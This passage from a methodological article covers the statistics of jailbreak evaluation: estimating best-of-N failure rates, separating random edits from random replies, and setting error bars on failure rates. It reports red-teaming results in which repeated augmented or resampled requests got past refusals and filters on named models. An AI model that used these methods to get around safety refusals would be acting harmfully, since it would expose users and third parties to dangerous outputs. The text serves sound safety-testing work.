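It also lets a tester run a cheap pilot on an older or smaller model, sort the requests into rough bands of difficulty, and build a set that covers the whole range. Requests that every model fails immediately, or that no model ever fails, do little to distinguish models. The circuit-breaking result suggests that the pilot will be less useful for a model with a new type of defence. Selecting requests by the results of the model under test, as Heverin did, is different because the sample then depends on the outcome being measured.

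Some of the shared difficulty may have little to do with the models. The same judge graded all of them, so a request for which it readily accepts vague replies will look easy on every model. So will a request that is barely harmful, like some that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a published set. It makes sense to read the easiest requests before treating failures on them as serious.

### How one long run gives the whole curve

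A tester who wants the failure rate at 10, 50 and 100 attempts does not need three experiments. Suppose the tester makes M attempts at a request, keeps all the verdicts, and finds k failures. Any N of those attempts could have been a smaller test. The share of all possible groups of N that contain at least one failure is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all groups of N, and C(M − k, N) counts the groups made up entirely of passes. If fewer than N attempts passed, every group must include a failure and the result is 1.

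Take M = 100, k = 3 and N = 10. The chosen ten miss all three failures only if the failures fall among the 90 attempts left out, which has probability

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) = 0.727.

The estimated 10-attempt failure rate for this request is therefore 27.3%. Repeating the calculation for every N from 1 to 100 gives the request's curve, and averaging the curves over all requests gives the curve for the set. Estimating failure rates for N greater than M requires a statistical model.

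*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies this estimator to harmful requests and credits it to Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 to score AI-written programs. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, and adds the average position of the first failure when the stored attempts are shuffled. That position is (M + 1)/(k + 1), or about the 25th attempt in the example.

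A more obvious method is to estimate p as k/M and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the example this gives 26.3%, which is close. However, simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* show that this shortcut is biased, and the bias can be large when failures are rare and N is close to M. If the true rate is 1% and M and N are both 100, the correct answer is 63%, but the shortcut averages about 47% over many repetitions. The estimate of p varies from run to run, and this variation lowers the average, just as differences between requests do.

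The without-replacement formula avoids this bias. Each group of N independent attempts is a fair N-attempt test, so the average over all groups is correct in expectation. The estimate from a single run can still be far from the true value. For one request with N = M, for example, it is always 0 or 1.

Hughes and colleagues used a bootstrap, which reuses stored data to imitate repeated experiments. For each request, they drew attempts at random from the stored run, without replacement, until they hit the failure or had drawn N attempts. They did this 100 times and averaged the results. They also fitted a power law to the resulting curves to forecast outcomes for larger values of N.

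The drawing step resembles the formula above, but the data differ because each run stopped at its first failure. A run of n attempts that ended in a failure therefore contains exactly one failure. With M = n and k = 1, the formula reduces to N/n for any N up to n, and the 100 simulations only approximate that fraction.

The fraction is too high on average, because the run ended on a failure rather than after a number of attempts M fixed in advance. For a request that fails on 0.1% of attempts, the true 100-attempt rate is 9.5%, but the bootstrap gives about 28% on average. The paper describes the first failures as spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If they were spread exactly evenly on that scale between 1 and 10,000 attempts, half would come within 100 attempts, but the bootstrap would put the share at 61%. The shares in the last column of the table are therefore probably too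 high, perhaps by around ten percentage points. The 10,000-attempt rates don't have this problem, because at the full budget the method counts the requests that failed.

When runs stop at the first failure, counting the requests whose first failure came at or before attempt N gives the same result as an N-attempt test. If resources allow, it is better to run a fixed M attempts per request regardless of failures, since this also shows whether a request failed once or hundreds of times.

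### Copies that are not new attempts

The formula gives the share of stored groups that contain a failure, regardless of where the data came from. That share is a valid estimate of the success rate of someone who tries N times only if each stored attempt is an independent draw. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists independence among the estimator's assumptions, along with having many more stored attempts than N.

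Under deterministic decoding, a second verdict on the same text only repeats the first. Suppose a tester sends ten different augmentations ten times each, and one of the augmentations fails. The estimated 5-attempt failure rate is 50% based on the ten distinct attempts, but the formula gives 42% when applied to all 100 stored verdicts, ten of which are failures. It also gives values for every N up to 100, although the tester tried only ten different augmentations.

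Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own data. One branch of their experiment sent the same text 100 times for each request, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The replies differed only because of small numerical variations caused by how the server grouped its work. Every reply looked normal, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. The per-attempt failure rates were still usable as single-attempt rates, but the 100-attempt rates reflected server noise. The team reran all the experiments at temperature 1.

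They recommend a check that uses only the stored replies. It divides the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts, then takes the median over requests. After the repair, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments. A low value calls for a closer look but does not prove a fault, because a filter may answer a hundred different messages with the same standard refusal. Counting the distinct augmented texts as well will usually show whether there is a fault.

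Duplicates that arise by chance are harmless. Random drawing will sometimes produce the same text twice because a short request allows a limited number of light edits. Both draws belong in the count, since anyone who repeated the test would get such duplicates at the same rate. Removing them would change the distribution being sampled.

### Repetitions in 2026

Zhang and colleagues repeated the character edits with 100 HarmBench requests and 100 attempts at each, using GPT-5-mini as the judge. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least once on 89% of requests, Qwen 2.5 7B on 92%, Gemma 2 9B on 62%, and Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, on 95%. Gemma failed on 4.3% of individual attempts. If every request had been equally likely to cause a failure, it would have failed at least once on about 99% of them, so the observed 62% shows that its failures were unevenly spread across requests.

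They also placed LlamaGuard 3, a classifier that screens incoming messages, in front of Llama 3.1 8B. The per-attempt failure rate fell almost 50-fold, from 11.3% to 0.23%, but the 100-attempt rate fell less than sixfold, from 89% to 16%. Reporting only the per-attempt rate would greatly overstate the filter's protection against a persistent user.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used the published program and settings from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* to test a new safety training method. Before this training, Llama 2 7B failed on 91% of requests within 1,200 attempts and on 98% within 3,600, with no further rise up to 7,200. The training lowered the 7,200-attempt rate to 14%. For Gemma 2 2B, it lowered the rate from 82% to 12%, and three existing methods reached 8% to 12%. Training can therefore make at least small models much more resistant to these edits. As with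 the adversarially trained Zephyr, we cannot tell from the failure rates alone whether the retrained models still answer harmless requests written in the same garbled style.

Biroli went back to 10,000 attempts per request, with 400 requests and two Qwen 2.5 models, and continued each run after the first failure. The main experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, which requires access to the model's internals. Biroli chose a noise level at which the typical request failed on 1% to 5% of attempts, so the overall failure rates depend partly on that choice.

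On the 3-billion-parameter model, every one of the 400 requests failed at least 90 times in 10,000 attempts according to the main judge. Five requests never failed according to a stricter judge, and 39 never failed if both judges had to agree on a failure. The share of requests that failed at least once was therefore 100%, 99% or 90%, depending on how failures were judged.

These three repetitions used open models released in 2023 and 2024, and none covers a current frontier model. Biroli attributes this to the computing power required and to the terms of service of the companies that sell access to frontier models.

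## Experiments that separate random edits from random replies

At ordinary temperatures, each augmented attempt gives the model a new text and also draws a new reply. If the model first complies on the 40th attempt, the edit may have broken the refusal, or the model may have happened to draw a reply that the original wording could also have produced. The remedy depends on which it was. Vega and colleagues suggest correcting typos before a message reaches the model, which could help if the edits broke the refusal but not if the model sometimes answers the original wording too.

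### Several replies to each augmentation

A crossed design separates variation due to random edits from variation due to random replies. The tester draws N augmentations of a request and collects M replies to each, which gives an N × M grid of verdicts.

Suppose one augmentation in ten always fails and the rest never do. Ten augmentations with one reply each find a failure 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). Ten replies to a single augmentation find one only 10% of the time, because the result depends only on which augmentation the tester drew. If instead every augmentation fails on one reply in ten, both designs find a failure 65% of the time. The table adds a case in between and two other ways to divide ten attempts. The per-attempt failure rate is 10% in every case.

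| How failures are spread over augmentations | 10 augmentations, 1 reply each | 5 augmentations, 2 replies each | 2 augmentations, 5 replies each | 1 augmentation, 10 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten always fails | 65% | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| One in five fails half the time | 65% | 56% | 35% | 20% |
| All fail one time in ten | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

With one reply per augmentation, the three cases look identical. Using one reply per augmentation also gives the best chance of finding a failure in a fixed number of attempts, and most other ways of splitting the attempts do worse. A tester who only wants to find failures has no reason to collect second replies, but cannot tell where the failures come from without them.

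Two replies per augmentation are enough to tell the cases apart. With 100 augmentations and two replies to each, both replies should fail for about ten augmentations in the first case, five in the second and one in the third. Equivalently, the tester can take augmented texts that have failed once and send them again. The chance that such a text fails again is

(average of p²) / (average of p),

where p is the failure rate of a single augmented text and the averages run over all augmentations of the request. It comes to 100%, 50% and 10% in the three cases. The closer this repeat rate is to the ordinary per-attempt rate, the less the particular edit matters.

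The grid contains only altered texts, so it still needs a baseline. The tester can get one by plain resampling, which means sending the unaltered request many times at the same temperature and counting failures the same way. Biroli measured full grids of augmentations and replies on open models and fitted a statistical model to them, but most other experiments cover only one or two parts of the design.

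### Repeating the unaltered request

Larsen (December 2025, revised October 2026) did not edit the requests, so the study isolates the randomness of replies. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the 876 requests changed verdict across the 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five random seeds. The table shows Larsen's results at each temperature for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns compare one or three replies with the majority verdict from all five seeds.

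| Temperature | Requests whose verdict changed between seeds | One reply agrees with the majority | Three replies agree with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 90.3% | 94.8% |

A different judge produced the first column, so it is not exactly comparable with the other two. With all four temperatures pooled, agreement rose from 92.5% for one reply to 97.8% for ten.

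The revised paper recommends one reply per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more than three at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures. This replaces a flat minimum of three, which a few passages still repeat. The data do not show how many replies are enough at high temperatures, because the experiment collected only five per request and used their majority as the reference, which all five together match automatically.

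These recommendations are for recovering the majority verdict, which is easier than finding rare failures. If a request fails on 10% of replies, the majority of three replies will be safe 97% of the time, which is the correct answer by Larsen's standard. But three replies will include at least one failure only 27% of the time. Finding out whether a request ever fails takes many more replies than recommended.

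Larsen's counts of full compliance are closer to that question. Of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies, and only about one in eight of those did so every time. The median expected number of queries needed to get a compliant reply was two for these 454 combinations. This median excludes every request that happened not to fail in 20 replies, so it doesn't measure the wait for requests with rarer failures.

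Requests were most often unstable where the rules are unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies received the same verdict. By that measure, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Plain resampling should therefore find more failures in a set of borderline requests than in a set of clearly dangerous ones.

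The judge also adds a little variation. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave character-for-character identical replies under all five seeds at temperature zero, but the judge's verdicts still differed between the identical replies for nine of those requests. A crossed design can measure this variation with little extra compute by having the judge score some stored replies twice.

Chouldechova and colleagues took plain resampling much further. They sent each of 160 requests from an earlier comparison of attack methods, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, at a temperature well above the usual range. The model failed at least once on 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, the best of 17 purpose-built attack methods had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. Much of those methods' apparent success may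 therefore have come from making about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should credit a new method's success to the method itself only if it beats plain resampling.

The 83% is not a general estimate of the effect of repetition. In the earlier comparison, the model failed on 31% of these requests with a single unaltered attempt, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that answering many of them would break no reasonable policy. Their judge also differed from the one in the earlier comparison, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable. With a different set of requests, Vega and colleagues got 26% for the same model after 25 plain replies at temperature 1.

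### Two conflicting comparisons with plain resampling

Two of the studies described earlier compared random edits with plain resampling directly, and their results seem to disagree.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that randomly editing requests was much more effective than repeating them unchanged. Hughes and colleagues sent each of their 159 requests 500 times unchanged, at temperature 1, and compared the results with those for augmented attempts.

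| Model | 500 plain attempts | 50 augmented attempts | 500 augmented attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 19% | 42% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3% | 34% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 8% | 23% |

The augmented figures come from the paper's cost table. The running text gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 500 attempts, which looks like a swap of the two models. The plain figures are less certain because the text gives only how many times higher the augmented rates were (22 times in one case and 3.5 times in the other two). The table above treats these multiples as swapped too. If they were not, the plain rates would be about 3% for GPT-4o and 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

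The augmented rates probably also have the upward bias described earlier, perhaps around ten percentage points. Neither problem removes the gap for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 50 augmented attempts succeeded on more requests than 500 plain ones.

Hughes and colleagues also ran the augmented attempts at temperature zero, where nearly all the variation comes from the edits. After 10,000 attempts, the failure rate of Claude 3 Opus was only 0.7 points lower than at temperature 1, while that of Gemini 1.5 Pro was 27.7 points lower, down from 50%. Varying the replies as well as the edits therefore added little to Claude's failure rate but much more to Gemini's. Repeating unaltered requests at temperature zero barely raised the failure rate of any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

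The results of Vega and colleagues suggest the opposite. The table shows failure rates after 25 attempts, averaged over the three types of character edit. In the last column, an edited request counts as broken if even one reply is flagged. The other columns for edited requests use the paper's thresholds.

| Model | Plain, temperature 0 | Edited, temperature 0 | Plain, temperature 1 | Edited, temperature 1 | Edited, temperature 1, one flag enough |
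|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 29% | 26% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 36% | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 21% | 34% | 21% | 28% |
| Phi 3 Small | 17% | 37% | 40% | 44% | 60% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47% | 66% | 77% | 74% | 82% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41% | 60% | 87% | 69% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 86% | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Zephyr 7B | 86% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

The gains at temperature zero mostly disappeared at temperature 1. At this higher temperature, under the paper's thresholds, edits raised the rate by about four points on Llama 2 and Phi 3, made almost no difference on Llama 3, and lowered it on the other five models. Deleting characters worked better than the other edits and still raised the rate by four to seven points on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. Inserting strings lowered the rate on all eight models.

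It is unclear whether the baseline rates come from one reply per request or 25. A caption gives the number as one, but the description of the experiment implies 25. The sharp rise with temperature fits 25 better, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that Llama 2's single-reply rate barely changed over the usual range of temperatures.

In Vega and colleagues' experiments, random edits raise the failure rate less at temperature 1 than at temperature zero, mainly because unedited requests fail more often at temperature 1. The failure rate of edited requests is also about two to nine percentage points higher at temperature 1 on six of the eight models, and about the same on Llama 3.1 and Zephyr. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that random replies tend to make models safer, or its suggestion that companies could reduce the risk by not letting users set the temperature to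 zero.

### Why the two comparisons differ

Different thresholds for counting a request as broken explain part of the conflict. Vega and colleagues required only one flagged reply in 25 for an unaltered request, but two or three for a request with character edits. When one flag is enough for both, requests with edits are broken more often than unaltered ones on five of the eight models, by 10 to 20 points on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

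The stricter thresholds were meant to offset the judge's false alarms, however. In a sample that people checked, the judge raised at least one false alarm on 16% to 20% of the character-edited requests that had no real failure, compared with 2% of the unaltered ones. The 2% may be too low for this comparison if the sample consisted mostly of replies at temperature zero, because the judge has little chance to err when all 25 replies are identical. The real effect of the edits probably lies between the last two columns.

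Whether edits or plain resampling breaks more requests can also depend on the number of attempts. Suppose that, without edits, 20 of 100 requests each fail on 10% of attempts and the rest never fail. With edits, 60 requests each fail on 1% of attempts and the rest never fail. After 25 attempts per request, resampling has broken about 19 requests and edits about 13. After 500, resampling has broken 20 and edits about 60. In this example, edits lower the average failure rate per attempt from 2% to 0.6%, but more requests can fail.

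This cannot be the whole explanation, because the edits in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* already did much better than plain resampling on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 50 attempts. Those edits were also much heavier than the ones used by Vega and colleagues, who tended to find larger gains from stronger character edits at temperature zero. Neither study tested both kinds of edit on the same model.

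The requests and models differed as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly every unaltered HarmBench request on the first try, so few refusals were unstable enough for resampling alone to overturn. Vega and colleagues used smaller open models and a set of requests that includes ordinary medical and legal advice. Larsen's results suggest that borderline requests like these are the most likely to fail under plain resampling, which leaves fewer failures for edits to add.

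The most plausible reading is that random edits add most when a model refuses the clean wording almost every time, and when the edits are heavy. Llama 3.1 8B does not fit this neatly, because light edits reduced its failure rate under either way of counting, even though its plain failure rate was among the lowest at temperature 1. Settling this would take one experiment that compares plain, lightly edited and heavily edited versions of the same requests on the same models, with the same number of attempts and the same judge.

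### Whether a failing text fails again

Hughes and colleagues also took each augmented text that had produced a failure and resent it 100 times. The table gives the average share of these replies that failed.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
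| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

The averages over the six models are 28.6% at temperature 1 and 32.8% at temperature 0. The paper's caption gives 32% and 47%, which do not match the table's rows. The reported averages at temperature 1 were 25% for images and 15% for audio.

Most failing texts therefore do not fail reliably. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method exploits randomness in the system rather than finding reliable attack texts. They also found no significant relationship between the edits that worked and the content of the request, and the models could not describe a difference between failing and harmless edits.

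But the particular text still matters a lot. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least half of the requests had not failed after 250 augmented attempts, so a typical request failed on well under 1% of attempts. When a text did fail, new replies to that same text failed 46% of the time on average. Some of this difference comes from easy requests, which fail often under any edit, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Measuring their contribution would require comparing the repeat rate with the per-attempt rate for each request.

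The repeat rates are also consistent with the temperature results. When Hughes and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' replies, the attack success rate barely fell for Claude 3 Opus, which had a repeat rate of 45%. It fell most for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the lowest repeat rate.

At temperature zero, most texts failed either nearly every time or hardly ever. The average failure rate of 33% therefore suggests that for about two-thirds of the texts, the model's default reply was safe and the original failure was a less likely sample.

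If a developer saves every augmented text that made a model fail, updates the model, and sends each text once more at temperature 1, many of the failures will seem to be fixed even if the update changed nothing. With an average repeat rate of 28.6%, about 71% of the texts would appear fixed. To measure the effect of the update, the developer has to send the same texts to both the old and new models, collect several replies to each text from each model, and compare the failure rates.

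## Sampling theory and the uncertainty of a failure rate

A measured failure rate is an estimate, and its likely error depends on how the tester spread the attempts over requests. For example, a test might use 200 requests, with 50 augmentations of each and one reply per augmentation. If the model fails on 300 of the 10,000 attempts, the per-attempt failure rate is 3.0%.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate over many repeated tests. For n independent attempts with failure rate p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.17 percentage points in this example. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 2.7% to 3.3%. A method of making 95% intervals works if, over many repeated tests, 95% of its intervals contain the true rate.

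### Three standard errors for one result

The figure of 0.17 points would be right if the tester had sent one augmentation of each of 10,000 different requests. With only 200 requests, the result also depends on which 200 the tester used. One request that the model often fails on can add dozens of failures.

The within-request correlation, ρ, measures this clustering. It is the variance of the per-request failure rates divided by p(1 − p), so it is 0 if all requests have the same rate and 1 if each request either always fails or never does. Suppose ρ is 1/11 in the example. The per-request rates then have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around their mean of 3%. If one attempt at a request fails, another attempt at the same request has a 12% chance of failing.

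With m attempts per request, clustering multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49/11 = 5.45. The standard error grows by the square root of that factor, to 0.40 percentage points, and the interval widens to 2.2% to 3.8%. The 10,000 attempts therefore estimate the failure rate on requests of this kind about as precisely as one attempt at each of 1,830 different requests would.

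Some testers care only about the 200 requests they have, for instance because they run the same list before every release. Sampling error then comes only from the augmentations and replies, not from the choice of requests, and the standard error is √((1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/n), or 0.16 points.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts treated as independent | 0.17 points | 2.7% to 3.3% | A test of 10,000 different requests |
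| Clustered by request | 0.40 points | 2.2% to 3.8% | Other requests of the same kind |
| Requests treated as fixed | 0.16 points | 2.7% to 3.3% | The same 200 requests with new augmentations and replies |

The tester can calculate the clustered standard error without estimating ρ separately. They work out the failure rate of each request, take the standard deviation of the 200 rates (5.6 points in this example) and divide it by √200, which gives 0.40 points.

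*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for tests of ability. It calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

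A claim that a model "fails 3% of the time on harmful requests" is about the wider population, so it needs the 0.40 figure. Even that figure is optimistic if the requests are not a random sample. It also leaves out mistakes by the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences between judges contributed more variance than differences between test items in one safety benchmark.

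### How large the mistake is in real data

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced clustered standard errors to the testing of language models. He compared them with ordinary standard errors on three public tests, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in many languages, and only 1.1 times as large on the third test. Evaluators have to calculate both errors to know how much they differ on a given test.

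*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the error in both directions by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. An interval that pooled all the runs was typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems. The second error was large because ρ was about 0.74. Most problems either passed or failed all five times, and pooling treats those stable differences between problems as noise. In the running example, where ρ is 1/11, pooling widens the fixed-request interval by only 5%.

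Pooling still happens in research on attacks. *The Great Pretender* (2026) ran 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and computed intervals as if all 5,000 observations were independent. For conclusions about new prompts, those intervals should be about 17% wider if ρ is 1/11, and twice as wide if it is 0.74. By contrast, *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents act illegally under EU law, made 600 augmented requests from 60 originals and grouped them by original when computing standard errors.

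*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) examines the design effect in a held-out experiment on school mathematics problems, where each template appears in many variants, much as one request appears in many augmentations. The standard deviation of a score based on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed the same width, and the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

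Qiu estimated ρ on a separate set of questions and used it to predict how much the standard deviation would grow. The textbook formula predicted a factor of 2.77, but the factor measured on the held-out questions was 3.52. Most of the gap came from drawing many templates from a small pool, which makes the 100-template score unusually stable. A version of the formula that corrected for this predicted 3.49. Widening the intervals by the design effect restored coverage to 93–98% for single-attempt scores.

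The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage reached only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The N-attempt failure rate has the same mathematical form, so it is safer to compute one N-attempt value for each request, using the formula for groups of N attempts, and then calculate the standard error from the spread of those values across requests.

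Requests can also resemble one another. If a set contains ten rewordings of each of 20 ideas, it has 20 independent units, and the tester should cluster by idea. The tester need not cluster by class of harm if every version of the test would use the same classes in the same proportions, because differences between the classes then don't add sampling error. Qiu found the same on a mathematics benchmark, where a strong apparent clustering effect vanished once each draw had a fixed mix of subjects and difficulty levels.

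### How to divide a budget between requests and augmentations

If obtaining more requests takes no extra time or money, adding requests reduces the uncertainty of the failure rate more than adding augmentations does. The table shows four ways to split 10,000 attempts across requests, with a failure rate of 3% and ρ = 1/11 in every case.

| Requests | Augmentations of each | Design effect | Standard error, other requests | Standard error, these requests |
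|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 19.1 | 0.75 points | 0.16 points |
| 200 | 50 | 5.5 | 0.40 points | 0.16 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.23 points | 0.16 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.17 points | 0.16 points |

Spreading the same number of attempts over 1,000 requests instead of 200 cuts the standard error of the estimated failure rate on other requests from 0.40 to 0.23 points. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves that, for a fixed total number of attempts, the variance rises with each additional attempt per request, so it is best to make one attempt at each of as many requests as possible.

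But good requests do cost something, since somebody has to write them and check that answering would really be a failure. If a new request costs c times as much as one attempt, the most precise use of the money is

m = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

attempts per request. With ρ at 1/11 this is √(10c). Ten augmentations per request are optimal when a request costs as much as ten attempts, and 50 are optimal when it costs as much as 250. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, 250 attempts cost 25 cents, and a request that one expert writes and another checks will cost far more than that. So the 200-by-50 design isn't as wasteful as the table makes it look.

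Each further repetition reduces the error by less. With 200 requests, the standard error is 0.51 points with ten augmentations of each, 0.40 with 50 and would be 0.36 with an unlimited number. That last 0.36 points comes from the choice of requests. In the running example, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 70% compared with a single run, because the failures are rare and scattered. On the programming problems of Zhou, Wen and colleagues, it would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%.

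Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise with less computation, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, which repeating the same questions can't reduce.

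Testers can also spend more attempts on the requests whose results vary most. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a pilot on every question, followed by further samples in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation. When failures are rare, this can badly underestimate the failure rate, because a request with no failures in the pilot has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no further attempts. Suppose every request fails 3% of the time, the pilot makes ten attempts at each, and each request with a pilot failure gets 40 more. If the tester pools each request's attempts from both stages, the estimated rates average only 1.2%. To avoid this, the tester can give every request some attempts in the second stage and calculate the rates from that stage alone.

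### When many augmentations per request are still needed

The table shows the precision of the per-attempt rate, but testers often want to know something else. Measuring a 50-attempt failure rate without extrapolation takes at least 50 attempts per request. Finding out which requests are weak also takes many attempts per request, about 300 if the failure rates of interest are as low as 1%.

Estimating ρ also requires repeated attempts at each request, because a single attempt cannot show whether failures cluster. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough on their programming test, but safety tests with rare failures need more. In the running example, a pilot with two augmentations of each of the 200 requests would contain, on average, less than one request that failed both times. Ten augmentations of each would give about 32 pairs of failures at the same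 request, which is enough for a rough estimate.

### Intervals when failures are few

The interval "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell-shaped normal curve. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in simulations that this interval is unreliable for small tests. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, averaged over true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

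The interval is less reliable than average when the failure rate is low. With 100 independent attempts and a true failure rate of 3%, it contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, mainly because about a fifth of such tests produce at most one failure, which makes the interval too short and too low to include 3%.

The Wilson interval fixes most of this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed share. It contains every rate for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of that rate. The interval need not be centred on the observed share, and it never shrinks to a single point.

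The exact 95% interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a failure rate if, at that rate, the chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed, or at most as many, would be below 2.5%. Its coverage is always at least 95% and usually higher, so it tends to be wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the tester believes about the rate before seeing data. If the prior is uniform, meaning that all rates from 0 to 1 are treated as equally likely, the distribution after k failures in n attempts is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The table applies all four methods to independent observations, such as one attempt at each of 100 requests.

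| Method | 3 failures in 100 | 0 failures in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.3% to 6.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Exact | 0.6% to 8.5% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.1% to 8.4% | 0.04% to 5.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for such data. Both are easy to compute, and which one is used matters much less than avoiding the method in the first row.

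All four methods assume independent observations, so a Wilson interval on 10,000 clustered attempts is still too narrow. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect first gives a reasonable approximation. In the running example, 3.0% of about 1,830 effective attempts gives a Wilson interval of 2.3% to 3.9%, close to the clustered interval above. This correction is unreliable with only a handful of requests, because the estimate of the design effect is poor. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own rate, and all the rates come from a common distribution, had the right coverage at every size.

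The common distribution is important. If a tester instead gives each of the 200 requests its own uniform prior, a request with no failures in 50 attempts gets an estimated rate of 1/52, or 1.9%. The average estimate over all requests is then 4.8%, although the observed rate is 3.0%. Each prior does little harm by itself, but together they amount to a strong and wrong assumption that most requests fail fairly often.

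*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines separate estimates for each request into a distribution for other summaries, such as the failure rate of the worst request or the number of requests whose failure rate exceeds some threshold. Its method also chooses which request to sample next. This would invalidate ordinary intervals based on a fixed sample size, but not a Bayesian posterior. Choosing requests this way saved over 40% of the runs on two tests of AI agents, but few on 100 harmful prompts sent to GPT-4o-mini, because the model treated nearly all of them the same way.

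### What zero failures show

Suppose another test sends 50 augmentations of each of 60 requests and finds no failures at all. Let q be the share of all such requests that would fail at least once in 50 attempts. The chance that 60 randomly chosen requests all pass is (1 − q)^60, which drops to 5% when q reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

This is the upper 95% bound on the share of such requests. It is lower than the 6.0% in the table because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. For larger numbers of requests, 3 divided by the number of requests is a good approximation of the bound.

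The 3,000 attempts give an upper bound of 0.1% on the average per-attempt failure rate of these 60 requests. That bound applies to other requests only if failures are weakly clustered by request. If 4.9% of all requests always failed, a random sample of 60 would miss every one of them 5% of the time, however many augmentations the tester made. Without an assumption about clustering, the upper bound on the per-attempt rate for the wider population is therefore 4.9%. More augmentations of the same 60 requests would not lower it, and getting it down to 1% takes 299 requests without a failure.

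The absence of failures on a single request is even weaker evidence, because after fifty attempts without a failure, the upper bound on that request's failure rate is still 5.8%.

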